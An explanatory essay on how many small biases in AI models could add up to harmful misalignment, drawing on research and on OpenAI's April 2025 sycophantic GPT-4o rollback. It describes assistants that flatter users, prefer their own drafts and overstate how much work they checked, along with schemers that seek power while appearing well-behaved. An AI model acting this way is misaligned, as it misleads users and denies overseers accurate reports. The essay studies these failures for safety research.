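# Misalignment as the sum of many small biases, each harmless on its own

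## What it would mean for misalignment to have no single source

In AI research, misalignment means behaviour that departs from what a system's developers or users intend, for reasons other than lack of ability. For example, a chatbot is misaligned if it can do a sum but gives the wrong answer the user was hoping for, but not if it gets the sum wrong because it cannot do arithmetic. Much of the writing on misalignment concerns systems that pursue a wrong goal. Aggregate misalignment is a different possibility, in which many small biases together produce harmful behaviour, though none of them would cause the harm alone.

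In a hypothetical case, a company that makes hospital beds relies on an AI assistant for planning, and the assistant has three mild habits. It flatters slightly, rating a six-out-of-ten plan at six and a half when the person asking clearly likes it. It rates its own drafts slightly too high. It also slightly overstates how much work it has finished, reporting that it has checked all 40 supplier quotes when it has checked 37. The head of sales asks about opening a factory abroad, and the assistant calls the idea promising, with caveats. It writes a forecast, compares it with one from the finance department and recommends its own, which is slightly more optimistic because it started from the sales head's framing. Then it reports that the costs are in order. The three quotes it skipped were the hard ones to check, and two of them are badly out of date. The company builds the factory and loses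 a lot of money.

A reviewer who reads any one of these outputs finds a polite memo, a defensible ranking or a summary with a small omission. The assistant need not have wanted the company to fail. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes similar habits in real models. He reports that they oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on large tasks whose results are hard to check.

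Flattery of this kind is a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Researchers measure a disposition as a rate, because a single output proves little. Bias is the average departure from the intended behaviour, which remains when random variation averages out. Noise is the part of the error that varies at random between runs, with no consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as error = bias² + variance, where variance measures the noise. The researchers asked the same model the same question at least thirty times. Repeatedly choosing the same wrong option shows bias, while scattered choices show noise. When they averaged many answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to hard science questions, the variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. Small biases are therefore a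 more likely cause than small random errors when harm builds up.

### How training on feedback leaves small tilts

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual rule for turning comparisons into scores, puts the chance that raters choose answer A over answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of the reinforcement step, in which the trained model gives each answer a probability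 proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where β is how strongly training favours high scores.

As an invented example of how these formulas affect a slight bias, suppose that 55% of the time, raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief to one that corrects it. That corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. A model that gave the two answers equally often before training would agree with the user 55% of the time after training with β = 1, 73% with β = 5, and 88% with β = 10. The result also depends heavily on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to less than 3% at β = 5.

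Real reward models do have such biases, but not uniformly. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user voices a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, so on most of the others the same training would push towards correction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice) and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train popular reward models, human raters had picked the answer with jargon over the one without it 54.4% of the time, and the answer with list formatting over the one without it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers so that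 each pair differed mainly in one feature. Across the five, the presence of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's, so the model favoured, on average, what people in this controlled comparison mildly disliked. One reason such biases survive is that the features are partly useful as clues to quality. Longer answers are often more thorough, so a reward model that favours length will often be right.

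*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term mechanistic interpretability for the study of a model's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. While a model processes text, its internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a vector. A direction is a pattern in that activity, also treated as a vector, that they can read, strengthen or remove. They read it by measuring how far the activity points that way, and strengthen it by adding more of the vector. The simplest example is a single neuron, which adds one fixed vector to the model's running internal state, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable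 concepts, and circuits as parts of the network that together carry out a specific function. For example, "the user is upset" might be a feature, and the components that detect it and soften the reply might be a circuit. Researchers often use "feature" more loosely, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four different things they call features, from individual neurons to components of circuits.

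### Three ways small biases build up

Repetition is one bias acting over many outputs. An assistant that quotes every delivery date half a day too early does little harm to one customer but a good deal to a firm with ten thousand orders. Summation is several biases adding together. For example, flattery, self-preference (a model's tendency to rate its own output, or that of similar models, above equally good alternatives) and overstated progress can each make the same forecast slightly more optimistic. Interaction is when biases together have an effect that none has alone. Overstating how much work is finished does little harm if an independent reviewer checks it, and a reviewer's leniency towards its own text does little harm if the work is sound. But when a model with both biases reviews its own work, it approves unfinished work.

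The factory story includes both summation, in the forecast, and interaction, because a proper check of the quotes would have exposed the error in the forecast in time. For repetition and summation, the biases have to point in the same direction, because opposite biases offset each other.

### What "harmless on its own" can mean

"Harmless on its own" has at least three readings, which differ in how harm adds up across many biases. It can mean that a bias does no harm at all, in which case repeating or adding up such biases does no harm either, and only interaction between them could. It can mean that the harm is too small to notice. Or it can mean that harm begins only past some threshold.

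*Reasons and Persons* (Derek Parfit, 1984) describes two ways that unnoticeable harms can add up to severe pain. In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers turns a switch a thousand times on an instrument that hurts one victim. The victim can't notice the difference any single turn makes but ends up in severe pain, through repetition by one torturer. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. Every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers just as much, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls this second group the Harmless Torturers, and the harm they cause is a summation of one tiny turn from each of them.

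Parfit holds that pain can get worse by an amount the sufferer cannot notice, so a torturer can do harm even if nobody feels the difference he makes. His argument is about thirsty men and drops of water, but it works equally well for switches. If pain could not worsen imperceptibly, the pain after one turn would be no worse than before it, the pain after two would be no worse than after one, and so on. If "no worse than" is also transitive, meaning that it carries over along the chain, then the pain after a thousand turns is no worse than the pain before the first, which is absurd. One of the two assumptions must therefore be false. Parfit rejects the first. Anyone who keeps it has to give up transitivity and admit that a set of acts can do great harm although no act in the set does any, so the thousand turns together are harmful on either view.

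Shrader-Frechette (1987) objected that Parfit takes pain as the paradigm of harm and assumes that comparisons of pain are transitive. The objection about transitivity matters little here, since Parfit's argument also covers readers who reject it. The objection about pain seems, if anything, easier to answer for AI systems, because lost money and wrong answers exist whether or not anyone notices them, so a small loss is clearly still a loss. But Parfit's conclusion about blame does not transfer to biases. His verdict that each torturer acts wrongly relies on the torturers knowing what they are doing together, and a bias has no such knowledge. The people who could have added up its effects may still be to blame.

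Thresholds can also hide a bias's contribution to harm. A firm with cash reserves can absorb some bad advice before it fails, so a given bias may make no difference to whether it survives. Parfit describes a case with the same structure but a good outcome. Five people stand on a platform when four would be enough to save a hundred miners. Any one of them could step off without changing the result, although together they save the miners. Suppose, similarly, that four biases are enough to ruin a company and its assistant has five. The developers remove one, see no improvement, and wrongly conclude that it played no part.

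### One coherent goal, or many small tilts

The rival picture is that dangerous misalignment would come from one coherent goal, or one bad character, which shapes behaviour everywhere and which researchers could in principle locate. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue for a version of this in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They expect very capable systems trained on human feedback to plan towards internally represented goals, meaning that the systems consistently choose behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to outcomes they favour. A system can score well in training even if its goal differs from the intended one. In a toy environment they describe, an agent was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key, and keys were scarce. When testers made keys plentiful, the agent went on competently collecting them, though it could no longer use most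 of them. They argue that a far more capable system with a wrong goal would have reason to gather power and to look well-behaved in the meantime. This gives the rival picture an advantage as an account of catastrophe, because a slight tendency to flatter involves neither planning nor concealment.

Training might produce one goal or a bundle of habits, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives arguments on both sides. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever patterns in a model lead to high-scoring behaviour, and very different patterns can do so. The model might be a fitness-seeker, which pursues high scores or its own continued influence for their own sake. It might be a schemer, which scores well in order to gain power for some other long-term end. Or it might be a kludge, a patchwork of narrower motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection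 model* gives sycophantic remarks to the user as an example of what a kludge pursues. The main argument against kludges is that they handle unfamiliar tasks badly. Whenever a model has no habit that fits a training task but can work out what would score well, training strengthens the more general motive. However, developers may use only a few kinds of grading, in which case a few habits are enough.

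The evidence about current models is mixed. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt speculates from his own use of the models that a kludge drives much of what he calls apparent-success-seeking, which is trying to look as if a task was done well, possibly at the expense of doing it well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that a modest motive could develop during deployment into more coordinated, long-term misalignment. Experiments on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example, also point to a shared cause in at least some models. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from noise, which fits neither picture especially well. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they expect bias to dominate where the training objective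 is badly specified. A reward model that scores agreement too highly is an example of such an objective.

How researchers should look for misalignment depends on whether it has one source or many. If it comes from one goal or character, they can look inside the model for the direction or circuit behind it, or set up situations in which it would show. If it comes from many small biases, a single act may not reveal it, so researchers have to compare rates over large numbers of outputs and trace each bias to the feedback that taught it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards monitoring them and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Those causes will be easier to find if there are only a few.

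The two explanations also differ on what a fix would do. If misalignment has a single cause, removing it should reduce flattery, self-preference and overselling together. A partial fix could be worse than none, because, as Ngo and colleagues point out, penalising the misbehaviour that supervisors catch can teach a system subtler misbehaviour. If misalignment comes from many small biases, correcting one should leave the others roughly unchanged, or may even enlarge them. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty on long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. The pressure to score well had moved from length to something else the reward model favoured.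 Lamparth and colleagues also examined 30 published attempts to correct biases, and none reported the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias and not merely moved it.

This result also shows that the word "source" is ambiguous. Several biases may have one cause in training, such as a flawed way of grading, without having one cause inside the finished model. Greenblatt blames most of the overselling on poor grading of hard-to-check work. Saying that misalignment has no single source means that no one goal or component in the model produces it, though a single bad training practice could still have caused it.

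Stopping the harm with a single fix also doesn't show that it had a single source. When two biases interact to cause harm, removing either one may be enough to stop it. If someone had stopped the bed company's assistant from overstating its checks, the out-of-date quotes would have been discovered and the factory might never have been built, but the assistant would still have flattered the head of sales and preferred its own forecasts. A better test is whether the other tendencies also weaken when developers remove one supposed cause.

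## When small biases add up and when they cancel out

Small biases are more worrying than small random errors because they add up faster over many decisions. Suppose an AI assistant makes n decisions of the same kind. Each decision misses the intended result by m on average, plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation s, which is roughly the typical size of a random miss. The biases all have the same sign, so they total nm after n decisions. The random errors partly cancel. If they are independent, their variances add, so their total has a variance of ns² and a standard deviation of s√n. The total bias therefore grows in proportion to n, while the typical size of the total random error grows only with √n. The two are equal when nm = s√n, or n = (s/m)², after which the bias is larger.

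Suppose an assistant pays a firm's invoices. Its payments are typically off by £100, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and on average are £1 too high. In units of £100, m = 0.01 and s = 1, so the total bias equals the typical size of the total noise after (1/0.01)² = 10,000 invoices. The last column below assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Invoices | Overpayment from bias | Typical size of the noise | Chance that the firm has overpaid overall |
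|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £100 | 50.4% |
| 100 | £100 | £1,000 | 54% |
| 10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £100,000 | almost certain |

An auditor who adds up the first hundred invoices has a 46% chance of finding that the firm paid too little. After a million invoices, the firm has lost about a million pounds, give or take a hundred thousand. The number of decisions needed for a bias to outweigh the random errors grows with the square of the ratio of random error to bias, so a bias half as large needs four times as many decisions. The number of outputs a tester must collect to detect the bias depends on the same ratio.

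The calculation assumes that an overpayment on one invoice makes up for an underpayment on another. Not every harm cancels this way. If an assistant recommends drug doses, too much for one patient does not make up for too little for the next. If the harm to each patient grows with the square of the dosing error, the expected harm per patient is m² + s². With the same values of m and s, noise causes 99.99% of that harm, however many patients there are. Small biases overtake noise only where the effects of separate decisions add up to one total, such as a budget, a forecast or the overall shift in opinion among a chatbot's users.

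### When errors are correlated

The square-root rule also depends on the random errors being independent. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is s√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). A correlation of only 0.01 raises the noise after 10,000 invoices from £10,000 to about £100,000, ten times the bias. Over longer runs the noise and the bias both grow in proportion to n, so the bias stays smaller than the noise unless ρ is below (m/s)², which here is 0.0001.

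This makes bias less dominant, but it also puts the total further off than before. Errors become correlated when they share a cause, such as a price list that is too high in some years and too low in others. Within any one year, the shared error behaves like a bias, and it counts as noise only when averaging over many years. Whether an error is bias or noise therefore depends on what one averages over. Hägele and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and vary the examples in the prompt and the random choice of words, so a quirk that one training run happened to produce counts as bias in their study, although it would be noise to someone who trained the model many times.

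A firm with a thousand human clerks has some protection against small biases that a firm with one AI system lacks. If each clerk has a personal bias of about £30 per invoice, some too high and some too low, the average bias across the workforce is about £1. A thousand copies of one model share the same bias, so their average bias is still £30.

Shorter-lived correlations matter less. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with every further step, the variance of the total triples and the crossover moves from 10,000 invoices to about 30,000. Active correction has a larger effect, because a firm that reconciles its payments with its suppliers' statements every month, and recovers what it overpaid, stops both the drift and the noise from accumulating. Hägele and colleagues point out that an AI system acting in the world often cannot make such corrections,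 because it cannot undo what it has done.

### Several biases at once

Now suppose an assistant has k different biases, each of which moves the same quantity, such as the profit in a forecast, by b. If they all have the same sign, they sum to kb. If each is equally likely to raise or lower the forecast, independently of the others, the sum has mean zero and standard deviation b√k, by the same reasoning as for noise. Twenty-five biases of 0.02 add up to 0.5 if they all have the same sign, and typically to about 0.1 in either direction if their signs are random.

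With noise of s = 1 in each decision, the accumulated effect of a single bias of 0.02 matches the typical accumulated noise after 2,500 decisions. With twenty-five such biases, this takes about 100 decisions if their signs are random and 4 if they all agree. Random signs cancel only partially, leaving a total bias that is typically about five times as large as a single one. The odds that all twenty-five signs agree by chance are about 1 in 17 million.

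Biases that only tend to agree in direction still add up, just as a slight bias adds up over many decisions. Suppose each bias has a probability p of raising the forecast. The expected sum is then kb(2p − 1), which exceeds the random part once k is greater than roughly 1/(2p − 1)². At p = 0.6, this takes about 25 biases. With 2,500 biases, still of size 0.02, the expected sum is 10 and the random part is about 1.

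Small biases therefore add up to large misalignment only if something makes them point the same way, and the most obvious candidate is a shared training signal. If graders score work by how good it looks, flattery, self-praise and exaggerated claims of checking all raise the score. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the average gap between what a model does and what its training objective rewards, and the gap between that objective and what the developers meant. They expect the first part to shrink towards zero, along with the noise, as models become more capable. The second would remain, and it would affect every habit that the same faulty objective had taught. Even so, the mixed results of Shapira and colleagues suggest that a shared signal may not push every case the same way.

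Uneven correction could have a similar effect. Users probably complain sooner when an assistant is pessimistic about their plans than when it is optimistic. Suppose twenty-five biases start with random signs, and developers find and remove every one that lowers forecasts. The dozen or so that remain sum to about 0.25, although nothing in training favoured optimism.

Similar models may also share their biases. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models get larger. If so, a second model's opinion will offset less of the first one's error as models grow. A model that judges or trains other models can also pass its own biases on to them. A single hidden goal would also make biases push in the same direction, so that pattern alone does not show whether the cause is a hidden goal or many small biases.

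### A company that promotes on slightly biased ratings

The standard demonstration that a small bias can build up comes from research on women's careers. In 1996 the psychologists Martell, Lane and Emrich published a computer simulation of a company with eight levels. According to Simpson's *Accumulation of Advantage and Disadvantage* (2010), the company started with equal numbers of men and women, promoted a certain percentage of staff to the next level in each round, and favoured men by "1%". The simulation ran until new employees had replaced all the original ones, according to *Why so Few, Still?*. By then 65% of the people at the top level were men.

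The "1%" in the 1996 model is the percentage of the variance in ratings that gender explains, according to *Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021), which built on that model. For two groups of equal size whose average ratings differ by d standard deviations, that share is d²/(d² + 4), so 1% corresponds to d ≈ 0.2. On a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the gap is two points. *Why so Few, Still?* calls it a 1% downgrade to women's evaluations, which suggests a gap of only half a point, with a woman scoring 49.5 where a man would get 50.

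A two-point bias is still small. If you pick a man and a woman at random, the man has the higher rating about 56% of the time. The bias is also realistic in size, since Du and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which gender explained 1% to 5% of the variance in hiring decisions.

The public script *simulator.py* simulates a similar company. It has 500 posts at the lowest level and 10 at the highest, and every employee gets one score on arrival and keeps it. In each cycle, a random 15% of the staff leave. The highest scorers from the level below fill the vacancies at each level, and new recruits fill the bottom. Nobody needs to discriminate when making promotions, because the scores themselves are slightly biased.

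### Why selection magnifies a small gap

A gap of 0.2 standard deviations produces a 65% majority because promotion selects people from the top of the distribution. Suppose men's and women's ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, but the men's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. If half of all employees pass, 54 men pass for every 46 women, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. The ratio rises to about 1.4 to 1 if only 10% pass, about 1.7 to 1 if 1% pass, and about 2 to 1 if 0.1% pass.

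The pattern follows from the formula for the bell curve. At a point x standard deviations above the overall average, the men's curve is higher than the women's by a factor of e^(0.2x), so each further standard deviation multiplies the ratio by about 1.22. The gap between the averages stays the same, but a small shift changes the thin tails of the curves by a large proportion. The 65% in the simulation corresponds to about 1.9 men to each woman. A single cut that passed roughly 3 people in 1,000 would produce the same ratio. A literal 1% downgrade, half a point on that scale, would give men only about 53% of the places at a cut that passes 1%.

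Repeated selection has a much larger effect if the company rates people afresh each time. Suppose an eight-level company has seven rounds of promotion, and half the candidates pass each one. If everyone keeps one score for life, the seven rounds amount to a single cut that passes 1 in 128, and men at the top outnumber women by about 1.7 to 1. If each round uses a new and independent rating with the same small gap, each round multiplies the ratio of men to women by 1.17, and the ratio at the top reaches about 3 to 1. A lifetime score includes the bias once, and selection magnifies it, whereas new ratings add the bias again at every round. Similarly, when a biased AI system screens the same material at several stages, making a fresh judgement at each stage does not protect against its bias.

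Selection can even turn noise into bias. Suppose an assistant drafts ten profit forecasts, each unbiased but with random error of standard deviation 1, and passes on the highest. On average, that forecast is 1.5 standard deviations too high, a bias 150 times as large as the m = 0.01 in the invoice example.

### Six biases in place of one

Du and colleagues replaced the single bias in ratings with six more specific ones documented in earlier research. In their simulated company, employees work on projects that succeed or fail at random, and they gain or lose credit towards promotion accordingly. Women get slightly less credit for a success and lose slightly more for a failure, and two similar penalties apply to their work in mixed teams. They also lose credit when they complain about unfairness, and they get fewer "stretch" projects, which count three times as much as ordinary ones. The researchers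 set the credit bias so that gender explained 2.2% of the variance in credit, which they translate into an average difference of 3% per project.

Men and women each made up half of every level without the biases, but men dominated the upper levels when all six were present. Small biases that applied often contributed most to the disparity. The bias in stretch projects had a large effect on individual careers and changed the gender balance at the top, but it occurred too rarely to change every level. A bias contributes roughly its size multiplied by the number of times it acts, so a reviewer who looks only for the largest single effects may miss the biases that matter most. The accumulated bias was still detectable in the records of women who reached the high levels. They had more successful projects behind them than men at the same levels because they had needed more successes to get there.

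The researchers designed all six biases to disadvantage women. They attribute this shared direction to social norms, and in a second experiment they made the strength of the bias depend on norms inside and outside the company. Earlier modellers had used a simpler rule, in which bias at one level increases as the share of women at the level above falls. Under a rule like this, each round of promotions makes the next one more biased.

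### What the promotion models leave out

Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, repeated the 1996 simulation and found that its result appears only under rather special conditions. At the usual pace of promotion, it takes decades to appear. The gap between the two groups' average ratings must stay constant, the ratings must have the same spread in both groups, and people must leave at random, at a low and constant rate. The bias had a weaker effect when departures depended more strongly on performance, and a stronger effect when fewer people left.

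Their extended version also showed that a difference in spread can often matter more than a difference in averages. On a bell curve, if men and women have the same average rating but the men's ratings vary 10% more, men outnumber women by about 1.8 to 1 among the top 1%, slightly more than with the 0.2 gap. Because both differences produce similar ratios, a lopsided result at the top is weak evidence about which one caused it. Meldgin and colleagues suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers might do more for women at the top than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations.

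*Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007), co-written by two of the original researchers, had already tested the effect of bias alone in simulated companies of three sizes. Raising the bias from 1% to 5% still left women's share of the upper levels above the researchers' 17% target. They then divided jobs into line jobs, which involve running the main business, and staff jobs, which support it. That division alone reduced the share of female chief executives to between 25% and 30%. Combined with the 5% bias, it reduced the share to 10% in small companies and 5% in large ones. Smaller companies generally had more women in the upper levels because fewer competitions separate the bottom from the top.

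These simulations show that a small, constant bias can produce a large disparity after enough rounds of strict selection. They can't show that such a bias is the cause of the disparity in any real company. The argument is stronger for AI systems in that they can get through thousands of rounds in the time a company takes for one, but weaker in that developers often replace models, and a new model may have different biases.

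### Errors that are mostly noise

How much of this applies to AI systems depends partly on how much of their error is bias. Hägele and colleagues measured this with error-incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, or variance/(bias² + variance). It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent tendency. A model can improve overall while its incoherence rises if its bias falls faster than its variance.

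The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, safety questions such as how a model would respond to being disconnected, and coding tasks in which models had to fix reported problems in real software. For the coding tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and compared the pattern with a perfect score.

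Longer reasoning or action went with a larger share of noise on every kind of task. Hard questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty might have explained this link. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was clearly more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger allowance for reasoning had a much weaker effect, slightly lowering the incoherence of every model except Sonnet 4.

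The results on model size are less uniform. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but at least as incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent, but the survey measured only people's impressions.

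Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected that the study's "incoherence" has little to do with the word's normal meaning, since a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. They also said that the write-up relied too heavily on the mixed results for model size. The researchers accepted part of this criticism and revised their blog summary. They now call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent, and state throughout that they are measuring the make-up of errors, not their number. They stood by their finding about the length of reasoning, which they consider their most robust.

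Another objection matters more for aggregate misalignment. A model that gets a hard physics question wrong usually does so because it does not know the answer, and a bias caused by lack of ability is different from one caused by a disposition. One of the researchers replied that the distinction was unclear, because a lack of ability can itself make a model tend to behave in a certain way. That is true, but it does not answer the objection. Most of the tasks measured ability, so the results provide little evidence about how consistent a model's flattery or overselling would be. The safety questions are more relevant, but in their open-ended form they have no agreed right answer from which to measure a bias, so the researchers could report only how much the answers varied.

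The critics also asked why anyone should be reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, whose incoherence is almost 1. The researcher answered that such a model would be safer because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and change over time, unless training had aimed it directly at a bad goal. This seems right for a plan that needs many consistent steps. But when losses simply add up, the total bias matches the typical total of independent noise after (s/m)² decisions, which here is a billion. A very widely used chatbot can give that many answers in days.

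The two perspectives give very different results for the invoice assistant. On a single invoice, its squared bias is 0.0001 times its variance, so its incoherence is 0.9999, and by this measure its errors are almost entirely random. For the total over n invoices, the incoherence is s²/(s² + nm²). With no change in the assistant, this falls to 0.5 after 10,000 invoices and about 0.01 after a million, by which point the firm has lost a million pounds. If the firm had the assistant process every invoice 32 times and paid the average, the noise on each would fall from £100 to about £18, but the firm would still lose the million.

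Low incoherence on individual tasks is no better a guide to the total. A second assistant might overpay half of the firm's suppliers by exactly £50 every time and underpay the other half by the same amount. Its error on each invoice would be pure bias, with an incoherence of 0. But if the two groups sent equal numbers of invoices, the errors would cancel and the firm's total spending would be exactly right.

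## The ChatGPT update that became too flattering in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the new version within days because it was too sycophantic. This may be a real example of aggregate misalignment, because OpenAI suspects that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked like an improvement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. It also told a user who had jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal that the idea had potential, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

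### From separate improvements to one model

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. For each update, engineers often test many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it before launch. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others measure whether users like it, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

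The candidate improvements for April included better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

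The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and users' reactions for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they quickly removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

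### Why every check missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. None of those it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, not flattery of ordinary users with bad plans.

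OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users liked the new model, but that is weak evidence of quality because the test measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on both.

The A/B tests may even have made the problem worse. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Among these, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing the version users like best is another round of selection, and it favours whatever they like, including flattery.

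Only the human testers noticed anything. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model informally, in what it calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI launched the model because the users who tried it had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

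OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy tests in its launch process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. A sycophancy test on the combined model would probably have caught the April problem even if nobody knew which change was responsible, but it would not help with a tendency that nobody has thought to test for.

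### Did the changes interact?

OpenAI said that each change "had looked beneficial individually," but this doesn't show that each was harmless on its own. The company's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so a change could have made the model much more sycophantic and still have looked beneficial.

Even so, the combined effect could easily have been much larger than the separate ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model is trained under the idealised rule from Shapira and colleagues, with β = 10, and initially agrees with a user's false belief half the time. The original mix of reward signals scores a correction 0.5 points higher than agreement, and each of three changes moves this gap 0.2 points towards agreement.

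| Changes adopted | Score of agreement minus score of correction | How often the trained model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0.7% |
| Any one | −0.3 | 5% |
| Any two | −0.1 | 27% |
| All three | +0.1 | 73% |

Each change alone adds about four percentage points, so testing them separately might suggest roughly 13% for all three together, but the actual figure is 73%. The changes interact in their effect on behaviour, even though their effects on the score simply add up, because the training rule turns a small difference in score into a large difference in probability when the score gap is close to zero.

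A new signal can also make the model agree more often without itself favouring agreement. If adding it halves the weight of the signal that penalises agreement, the gap in the example shrinks from −0.5 to −0.25, and the model agrees 7.6% of the time instead of 0.7%. This may be what OpenAI meant when it wrote that the changes had weakened its primary signal.

To find out whether this happened, OpenAI would have to train a model on every combination of the changes (eight models for three changes) and measure how sycophantic each one is. It has published no such comparison. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that OpenAI's teams found a single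 cause, too much weight in training on the exchanges users liked.

The problem had also begun before April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. These included the March version, known as GG, which the company had just gone back to. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The evidence fits the view that the April changes, mainly the user-feedback signal, made an existing tendency worse. The changes could plausibly have interacted, but nobody has shown that they did.

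### The small preferences inside reward models

Researchers knew before 2025 that human feedback can teach sycophancy. Anthropic had a test for it in 2022. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants in 2023, and also found that people in existing preference data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

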